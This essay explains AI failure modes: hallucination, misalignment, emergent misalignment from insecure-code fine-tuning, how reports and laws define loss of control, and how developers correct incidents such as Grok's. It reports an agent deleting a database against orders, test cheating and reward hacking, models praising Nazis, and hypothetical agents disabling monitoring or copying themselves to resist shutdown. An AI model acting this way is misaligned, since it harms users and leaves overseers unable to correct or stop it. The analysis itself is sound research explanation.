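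This is a real limit on any machine that has to answer every possible question. It matters less for a help desk, because the proof relies on correct answers chosen to make the models wrong, and customers don't choose their questions that way. A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and almost never be wrong in practice. For example, a model that failed only at adding numbers with more than a thousand digits would get infinitely many sums wrong, but hardly anyone needs those sums. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the result of Xu and colleagues but shows that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible.

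*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that reduces a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. The paper treats the earlier work as an argument that checking every fact in real time is impossible in practice.

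A model can avoid some of these results by declining to answer. The proof by Xu and colleagues counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that happens to be the true answer, but ordinary usage does not. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) says the unavoidable failures become hallucinations when the model "still produces an answer". Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their bound allows this because such a system is badly calibrated. If a model always says "I don't know" where the training text gives a date, δ, which measures miscalibration, is close to 1 and the guaranteed error rate drops to zero.

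A calibrated pre-trained model will inevitably hallucinate, and any model that must answer every question will inevitably make some errors. Neither result applies to a finished chatbot that may decline to answer. But such a chatbot also needs to decline at the right times, which current models don't do reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of SimpleQA's questions unanswered and still got 30% of all the questions wrong. A developer could push the error rate close to zero by making a chatbot decline far more often, but few people would want to use such a chatbot.

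### Wrong aims and resistance to correction

This theory doesn't assume that a model wants to deceive anyone. Many people in the field still use the distinction between mistakes and misalignment that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but has made a mistake. Teaching it more about the employer's tastes would make it more useful without making it more aligned.

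By this definition, Sam's email was a mistake if the model was trying to answer as a support agent should but lacked the right information. The word "trying" is hard to pin down. Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" and warns against simply assuming that an AI aims for whatever its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

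Hallucinations are hard to classify as either mistakes or misalignment. DeepSeek-V3 hadn't learned the birthday, which explains why its dates were wrong, but not why it gave a date at all after being told to reply only if it knew. If training had rewarded lucky guesses, the model would have learned to bluff, which the user didn't want. Many researchers use "misalignment" more broadly than Christiano, for any tendency to behave against the developer's or user's intentions. A habit of bluffing is misaligned in that sense, whatever the model may be trying to do, though each false date is still a factual error.

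Resisting correction is different from both making a mistake and having a misaligned aim. One bookkeeper may add up a column wrongly. Another may deliberately understate the profits to save the owner some tax, although the owner wants honest accounts. Both might correct their work as soon as the owner complains. A third, who hides the ledgers from the auditor, is resisting correction, and complaints no longer fix the problem. An AI agent would resist correction in this way if it switched off its own monitoring or copied itself to another server before an update.

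A system with a wrong aim can resist correction, since it will usually achieve less of that aim if people replace it. But it must also be able to foresee the correction and act against it, and a chatbot that only writes text has few ways to act. An aim can also be wrong without any resistance, as with the goblin habit, which OpenAI's own rewards had taught its models. Christiano separates alignment from precautions such as keeping an AI "in a really secure box", which are meant to work even if the AI's aims differ from its operator's.

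### Scattered and consistent failures

One bad answer seldom reveals whether a model failed at the right aim or had the wrong one. Repeating the question gives more information. An archer who misses the target in all directions has an unsteady hand, while one whose arrows all land in the same wrong spot may be aiming at it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how more capable AI systems are likely to fail. They split a model's error into two parts:

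error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In a version of the measure based on squared distances, a model that picks the wrong one of two options with probability p has a bias² of 2p² and a variance of 2p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. A model that is wrong in one run out of ten therefore has an incoherence of 90%, and one that is wrong every time has an incoherence of zero.

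The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about an AI's attitudes, such as toward its own shutdown. On all of them, incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

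Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions and may have become less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

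Averaging several answers reduces the scatter but not the bias. For o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so the average of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single answer, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works when a model can answer the same question repeatedly, but it can't undo an agent's action, such as deleting a file.

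Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence only partly supports this, because bias (consistent error) can occur without a wrong aim. A model that has learned a popular misconception, for example, will repeat it in every run. A system with a harmful aim might also pursue it clumsily, which would produce a lot of variance (errors that differ from run to run).

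The choice of tasks matters even more. Measuring bias requires a correct answer, so most of the tasks had one, and the researchers saw no meaningful fault in what these tasks rewarded. But faulty rewards are one of the main ways a model could acquire a wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from such rewards would dominate as models become more capable. The goblin habit is a harmless example of that kind of bias. The tested models also date from 2025, and the researchers did not investigate why longer reasoning leads to more scatter.

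### Harmful answers after narrow training

The hardest behaviour to classify was discovered by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked questions unrelated to programming, it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

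Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that they had instructed to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, and GPT-4o again gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training examples.

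These answers are hard to explain as mere failures of ability. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. As *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, an answer usually counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This excludes gibberish, such as a server fault might produce, and leaves fluent, harmful replies from a model that understood the question.

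Yet there is no obvious aim behind the replies either. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed", and praise for Nazis doesn't further the same plan as bad medical advice. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question in one run out of five, the squared-distance measure puts its incoherence at 80%, which makes the harmful answers look like accidents. But one specific change in training caused them, and a developer who treated each as a separate accident would miss that. Studies that Betley and colleagues review found features inside the models that may link the training to the harmful answers. One of them, which researchers labelled a "toxic persona", becomes stronger during training on insecure code and is then active in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that most work on the subject collects surprising cases without a principle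 that would predict them.

Narrow training can also increase hallucination. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They scored the increase in each behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model hallucinated on 20% of the questions before training and 60% after, the score is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.5.

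The average hallucination score was 0.73 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.41 for Llama-3.3-70B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its new errors may come from reduced ability. Llama lost less than two, which makes that explanation less likely for its errors. Some false answers may come from a change in what the model tends to do, while its knowledge stays largely intact.

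The two newest models hardly changed in this respect, with scores below 0.01. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed overall, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method covered too little of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B still became noticeably more deceptive. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different scores.

Emergent misalignment also seems to be reversible. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training on harmless examples, even from another subject, notably reduced it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples removed it almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could still switch the models from misaligned to aligned and back through repeated training. In these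 experiments, training easily changed the models' behaviour in both directions, and the models did not defend a misaligned aim against it.

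## How reports and laws define loss of control

Official documents on AI mostly mention loss of control as a danger from powerful future systems. Some of their definitions are wide enough to cover Sam's email about the one-device rule, while others would exclude even an AI agent that wiped a company's data. What counts depends largely on whether a definition is based on how hard it is to regain control, which abilities people have lost, or how much harm results.

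### Control that nobody can easily regain

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The word "anyone" makes this test hard to meet, because a model that its developer can't stop is still under someone's control if the owner of the data centre can cut the power.

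Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as one of two kinds of malfunction. The other is poor reliability, which means that a system often fails to do what its developer or user intends. They classify hallucinations as poor reliability, not as a minor loss of control. One of their examples, a system that cited nonexistent reduced fares for bereaved passengers, closely resembles Sam's email. They also write that their loss-of-control scenarios "are different from current instances" of AI behaving in unintended ways.

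The two malfunctions differ in kind as well as in size. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI could escape everyone's control only if it had the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. The relevant abilities include hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it. A model can invent a rule about logins without any of them. The opportunity depends partly on what people connect the model to. An AI with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself to new machines, but a customer service chatbot doesn't normally have that access.

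An early version of a leading chatbot, which produced threats such as "I can blackmail you" and "I can ruin you", is harder to classify under this scheme. Bengio and colleagues call it misaligned because nobody intended such outputs, but they don't say that anyone had lost control of it. They consider it unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse. In their view, misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a system can be misaligned while people are still able to switch it off.

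A false statement can therefore be a reliability failure, as Sam's was, or evidence of a tendency to undermine oversight. It would be the second if an agent switched off its own monitoring and then reported that the monitoring was still running. Someone who saw only the two statements couldn't tell which was which without knowing what the systems had done.

The wording of the definition has changed slightly since the 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues of Apollo Research pointed out that this left it unclear whether people had lost control if they could regain it only with great difficulty and at great expense. Under the 2026 edition, extreme cost is enough, though the definition gives no figure for "extremely costly".

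Stix and colleagues collected other definitions. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, keeps the phrase about having no clear path to regaining control. The research organisation RAND defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Some writers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Sam's email would not count as loss of control under any of these definitions, because Anysphere could correct it easily and the consequences were a refund and some angry customers.

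A narrow definition reserves the term "loss of control" for serious events, but it is of little use as a warning, because people can be sure that control is impossible to regain only after they have tried everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore study the abilities and tendencies that AI systems would need to have before control could be lost. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement may be out of date, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

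Their definition also covers only what they call active loss of control, in which an AI's own behaviour undermines control. In the passive kind, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them properly, which can happen without any errors. A support bot that never invented a policy might even make passive loss of control more likely, since its owner would see little reason to keep checking its answers.

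### Losing an ability

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control much more broadly, as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the definition in the International AI Safety Report, it sets no condition on how hard control is to regain, although Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and also chaired one of the working groups for the Code's safety chapter.

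The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They can also show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute says the Commission can enforce these obligations from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

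Stix and colleagues argue that people may already be losing control in the Code's sense. If a model cheats to get a high score on a test, its user arguably can't "reliably direct" it to do the task. They say the same of a coding agent that deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything. The argument extends easily to Sam, because Anysphere presumably wanted its bot to state only real policies, and a bot that sometimes makes up policies doesn't do that reliably.

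A developer can lose only the control it once had, and no developer has ever been able to dictate every sentence a chatbot writes. If a bot gave correct answers 96% of the time in March and still does in April, its developer has not lost any control. If an update made the bot ignore its system prompt, however, the developer would have lost an ability it had before the update.

The word "or" is also ambiguous. If a doctor says a patient has lost the ability to see or hear, most people understand that the patient can do neither. On that reading, humans lose control of a model only when they can't direct it, can't modify it and can't shut it down, which is nearly as demanding as the definition by Bengio and colleagues. Stix and colleagues assume losing any one of these abilities is enough. Their reading makes more sense for a document about risks, since a model that nobody can shut down is alarming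 even if it still follows most instructions.

The Code further narrows the definition by listing loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside large-scale cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The AI Act uses that term only for dangers that come from the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. A false email to a few programmers falls far short of that, but the same model's general tendency to ignore instructions might not if thousands of companies had built agents on it.

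The Code asks developers to assess and reduce the risk that people will lose one of these abilities, which makes sense to do before anyone has lost one. Its broad wording doesn't imply that each false answer is a case of lost control.

### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Another definition, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), takes the developer's point of view. It starts from four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. To see how they differ, suppose a company tells its support bot to answer every customer within a minute.

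- Under explicit control, the bot follows the order to the letter. It answers everyone within a minute, including customers whose questions it can't answer and a spammer selling watches.
- Under implicit control, it uses common sense to interpret the order. It ignores the spammer, since the company obviously didn't mean to include him.
- Under intention-based control, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned control", it considers what the company is likely to want. It concludes that the company wants satisfied customers, and passes difficult questions to an employee even though this takes longer than a minute.
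- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It starts giving refunds to customers who complain about slow replies, because it believes that the company would approve.

Perfect explicit control is impossible, because no system can fully obey an order such as "Disobey me". Yampolskiy also considers it unsafe, because taking orders literally can do harm. In the example, literal obedience would practically force the bot to make things up. Under complete delegation, the AI no longer follows human commands at all. With the two kinds in between, the more freedom a system has to interpret an order sensibly, the harder it is to predict what it will do.

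Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. They write that it occurs when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. In Sam's case, the developer is the unnamed company that trained the model, so what Anysphere could or couldn't do doesn't matter under this definition.

Whether an invented policy counts as a loss of control depends on what "behaviour" means. If it means individual sentences, no developer has ever had control of a chatbot, so none could have lost it. If it means general tendencies, hallucination is a poor example of lost control, because developers can measure how often a model hallucinates and can usually change the rate. The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins is a better example, because the company neither foresaw it nor kept it out of GPT-5.5. Read literally, the definition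 implies that OpenAI briefly lost control of how often its models mentioned goblins.

Uuk and colleagues accept that an AI could meet their definition just by being unpredictable, without pursuing any goal. But they assess only power-seeking AI, meaning AI that gathers resources, protects itself and resists interference because these things help with almost any goal. They chose this focus because people would find it much harder to recover from a system that resisted correction than from one that was only erratic.

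The review covered 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. These include strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate, but not hallucination. The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence from models released up to mid-2025. That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean the probability is low.

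They also distinguish control from alignment, since strong enough safety measures might keep even a misaligned system controllable. On this view, proof that a chatbot's false answers came from a misaligned aim wouldn't settle whether its developer had lost control.

### State laws that leave the term undefined

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but the law doesn't define "loss of control".

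The gap makes no difference in Sam's case, because the email injured nobody. It would matter if a chatbot invented a safe dose for a medicine and someone died after taking that dose. The death would satisfy the second half of the phrase, and the developer would have to decide whether giving the false dose counted as a loss of control.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests that chatbots' errors are not a loss of control. It lists models that "hallucinate" false content separately from scenarios in which models do harm without a human overseer's direct control. But its description of those scenarios is loose, since most chatbots answer most questions without anyone overseeing them directly.

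The committee's main illustration uses the term even more loosely. Dario Amodei, later a cofounder of Anthropic, once had an AI system learn a boat-racing video game. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The committee puts this example under the heading "Loss of control", although Amodei could presumably have ended the game at any time. If this example counts as loss of control, it isn't obvious why a chatbot's false dose shouldn't. A court would probably give more weight to the committee's separate listing of hallucinations, but the law's text doesn't settle the question.

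SB 53 has a second, more demanding provision on control. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or "evading the control" of its developer or user. Harm from such a risk also counts as a critical safety incident. Evading people's control normally means getting around their attempts to exercise it, which a chatbot doesn't do by inventing a policy.

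Suppose a model copied itself to other servers and its developer couldn't shut down the copies. Most researchers would call this a loss of control, but if it hurt nobody, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the provision on death or bodily injury. According to the committee, legislators deliberately limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The developer might still have to report the escape under another provision, which covers models that deceive their developers to undermine monitoring. That provision doesn't require an injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

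Two other states have copied this approach. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words about loss of control and evading control, again without defining them, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

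Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the law's list of critical safety incidents also includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, when developers will have to apply the same undefined term, "loss of control", in three states.

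### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Congress has a bill with a far more detailed definition. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, the day on which California enacted SB 53. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following, paraphrased here except for the last:

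- (A) acts against its instructions or programming;
- (B) departs from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- (C) changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission;
- (D) goes beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended;
- (E) pursues goals different from theirs;
- (F) undermines oversight or shutdown;
- (G) "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

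The definition covers only disasters if its closing words, about harm to humanity, apply to all seven items, but it covers almost any disobedient chatbot if they apply only to (G). Stix and colleagues quote all seven items as one sentence, which makes it easier to read the closing words as a condition on the whole list. In the official text, each item has its own paragraph, and the closing words are inside (G).

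American courts often apply a limiting phrase only to the words directly before it. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the Supreme Court gave the example of parents who warn their teenage son that they will punish him if he throws a party or does anything else that damages the house. If he throws a party, they can punish him even if the house is undamaged. The bill has much the same structure, with "otherwise" in place of "anything else".

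The words about humanity most likely limit only (G). If they limited every item, (F) wouldn't cover an AI that disabled its own off switch in a laboratory but was caught by staff before it did any damage, though a testing programme ought to be looking for exactly that. Some of the wording does support applying the limit to every item. The word "otherwise" suggests that the earlier items are also ways of being unpredictable and harmful, and "loss-of-control scenario" sounds like a name for something grave. A judge might rely on this to exclude trivial cases.

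On this reading, the definition covers a wide range of behaviour. Sam's email falls under (A) or (B) if Anysphere had instructed the bot to state only real policies. The poem in which DPD's chatbot mocked the company falls under (D), because a parcel company doesn't intend its bot to write such poems. OpenAI has forbidden Codex to mention pigeons, so a stray mention of them in an answer would fall under (A).

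Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one kind of "adverse AI incident", and the Department of Energy would test advanced models to find out how likely such incidents are. The fines, of at least $1 million a day, are for developers who refuse to take part and for anyone who releases a model without complying, not for the incidents themselves. The definition is so wide that testers who applied it literally would find every chatbot almost certain to produce a loss-of-control scenario, and Congress wouldn't learn which models are dangerous. Testers would have to grade the incidents by seriousness, but the definition includes no scale for doing so.

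The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to a committee on the same day. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. Hawley's bill then had two rivals, a "kill switch" bill from Senator John Kennedy and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. None of the three had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January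 2027.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace the language shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws before any court has interpreted it.

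### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose a scale in place of a single yes-or-no test. It has three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, for example the extinction of humanity.

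Degrees of loss of control differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI from doing more damage and by halting the process it set off. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up. Sam's email is low on both measures, because few people received it and Anysphere could halt the harm by disowning the rule.

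Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to see what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI could bring about a particular outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the EU Code's and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction and two in engineered pandemics. The others involve harms such as war, economic disruption and failures of critical infrastructure.

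The estimated damage determines each scenario's place on a graph of severity and persistence. Because the amounts vary so much, the graph uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

The top of the scale, 100, represents an event that costs $550 trillion. The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based this boundary on a 2011 assessment of national risks by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that amount for inflation.

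The scale can make small events look bigger than they are. If the one-device rule had cost Anysphere $1 million in cancelled subscriptions, the incident would be at 41, and the damage would have to be 1,400 times greater to reach the boundary at 62.

The boundary is partly a matter of choice. The same government assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure available. They stress that none of their boundaries are exact. Sam's email would be a deviation under either threshold, but the classification of an agent that caused $500 million of damage would depend on which one was used.

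A more serious weakness is that the graph plots the same estimate on both axes. Stix and colleagues lacked separate data on persistence, so they used their estimate of damage for it too, which makes every scenario as persistent as it is severe. Real failures can be one without the other. A minor habit that survived every attempt to retrain a model would be persistent but not severe, while an agent that destroyed valuable data in ten seconds and then stopped would have caused severe damage in a brief failure. The written definitions of the three degrees don't make clear which one covers a minor fault that nobody can remove.

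The review also contains no concrete example of a deviation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold. The lowest degree makes room for small failures that broad definitions seem to include, but the scenarios in the literature that are detailed enough to estimate their cost all describe something far worse than a chatbot error.

Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition, people may "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and others may then dismiss the whole idea as remote and speculative. A headline that calls Sam's email a loss of control could have this effect if readers learn that the "rogue" AI had merely got a policy wrong.

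Apollo Research's own scale could still mislead readers. It classifies a deviation as a degree of loss of control but leaves that phrase out of the category's name, perhaps to reserve it for worse events. A journalist could truthfully report that, by this classification, Anysphere had suffered the mildest degree of loss of control, and many readers would remember only "loss of control". Calling the email a deviation and saying how little damage it did is just as accurate and less likely to mislead.

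### Four cases compared

The table below applies the main definitions to four cases. The first is the invented policy in Sam's email, and the table assumes that Anysphere had told the bot to state only real policies. In the second, a fault in the machines makes a chatbot put Thai characters into English answers for a few days, until engineers fix the fault. In the third, an agent deletes a company's database after its user has told it to change nothing, causing far less than $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, which is hypothetical, an agent has copied itself to computers in many countries, and nobody knows how to shut down all the copies.

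The table's entry for the EU Code is based on Stix and colleagues' view that losing one ability is enough to count as loss of control. The entry for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is based on reading its words about harm to humanity as applying only to (G). The entry for California, whose wording New York and Illinois share, is based on the assumption that the models are large enough for the law to apply.

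| Definition | Invented policy | Stray foreign characters | Agent deletes a database | AI that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No. It is a reliability problem, and Anysphere could correct or stop the bot. | No. Engineers can repair the fault or take the chatbot offline. | No. The damage is serious, but people can stop the agent at once. | Yes. It is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. |
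| European Commission's Code | Arguable. The bot doesn't reliably follow instructions, but Anysphere has lost no ability that it had before. | Arguable. The developer can't reliably get clean text during the fault, but can still modify the system or shut it down. | Yes, if one failure is enough. The user couldn't reliably direct the agent. | Yes. People have lost the ability to shut it down. |
| Uuk and colleagues | Probably not. Nobody could predict the sentence, but developers can measure and reduce hallucination. | Probably not. The fault is a surprise, but it ends once engineers find it. | Unclear. It depends on whether the developer can prevent such behaviour in future. | Yes, if the developer can no longer steer the copies. |
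| State of California's SB 53 | Not reportable. Nobody died or suffered an injury. | Not reportable, for the same reason. | Not reportable. Lost data isn't a bodily injury, and the damage is too small for a catastrophic risk. | Reportable if it injures someone or causes a catastrophe, or if it deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises that risk. |
| U.S. Senate bill | Yes, under (A) or (B). The bot broke its instructions. | Probably, under (A). The fault makes the system act against its programming. | Yes, under (A). The agent disobeyed a direct instruction. | Yes, under (D), and also under (F) if it resists shutdown. |
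| Stix and colleagues | A deviation at most. The damage was small and easy to contain. | A deviation at most. A repair ends it. | A deviation. The damage is below $1.4 billion, and the agent is easy to stop. | Bounded if it does great damage but people can eventually contain it. Strict if the result is as bad and as permanent as extinction. |

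## How developers find, block and correct bad outputs

Many of these definitions depend on whether people can still correct or stop a system. Developers usually can, but doing so has taken them from a few hours to several months. They spend much of that time noticing the fault and finding its cause, and the rest depends on how they choose to correct it.

### The means of correction and their speed

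Developers test a model for faults before they release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates to ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI ran each new model through automated evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Experienced employees then talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause. In a final A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The company also tested for hallucination, but mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not normally have stopped a release.

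After release, developers monitor complaints, ratings and patterns of use. Monitoring doesn't correct faults by itself, and how quickly it reveals them depends on how conspicuous they are. People notice within hours if a chatbot praises Hitler, but a slight decline in the quality of the code it writes can go unnoticed for weeks.

The quickest corrections don't change the model's weights. A filter or a new line in the system prompt can take effect the same day, but a new instruction may cause a new fault. In April 2026 Anthropic told the models in Claude Code, its programming tool, to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In a broader evaluation after the release, performance fell 3% for two models, and Anthropic removed the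 instruction four days after introducing it.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model or of the software around it. Developers can use one without knowing why the new version fails, as long as they know the old one worked. A rollback also removes any improvements the update made, and if a fault has grown over several versions, there may be no good version to restore.

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can remove a bad tendency instead of hiding it. It is also the slowest remedy, often taking weeks or months, and it can introduce new unwanted behavior. A company can much more quickly switch off a whole chatbot or only a part of it, such as an optional personality, but users then lose whatever was switched off.

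### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on X, Musk's social network. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions one such reply to a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Platformer writes that the replies ceased within a few hours, whereas Newsday reported that they appeared to have stopped by the following day. The company published its explanation nearly two days after the change. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an employee had got around the company's code review, and users were the first to notice the result. Users had also been the first to notice a similar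 incident in February, when an engineer instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Some users asked Grok what had happened, and it quoted an instruction to accept the genocide story as real. This is weak evidence, because a model can invent an instruction. xAI did not disclose the wording of the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company said the change had violated its internal policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, check changes more strictly and monitor the bot constantly.

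Eight weeks later, Grok produced bad outputs again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update accidentally restored some old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. xAI noticed bad replies that morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

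To find the cause of Grok's behaviour, xAI's staff removed parts of its instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed, a method called ablation. They blamed three passages, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. If that post was extremist, Grok tended to echo it. The company then deleted the old code and reorganised the system.

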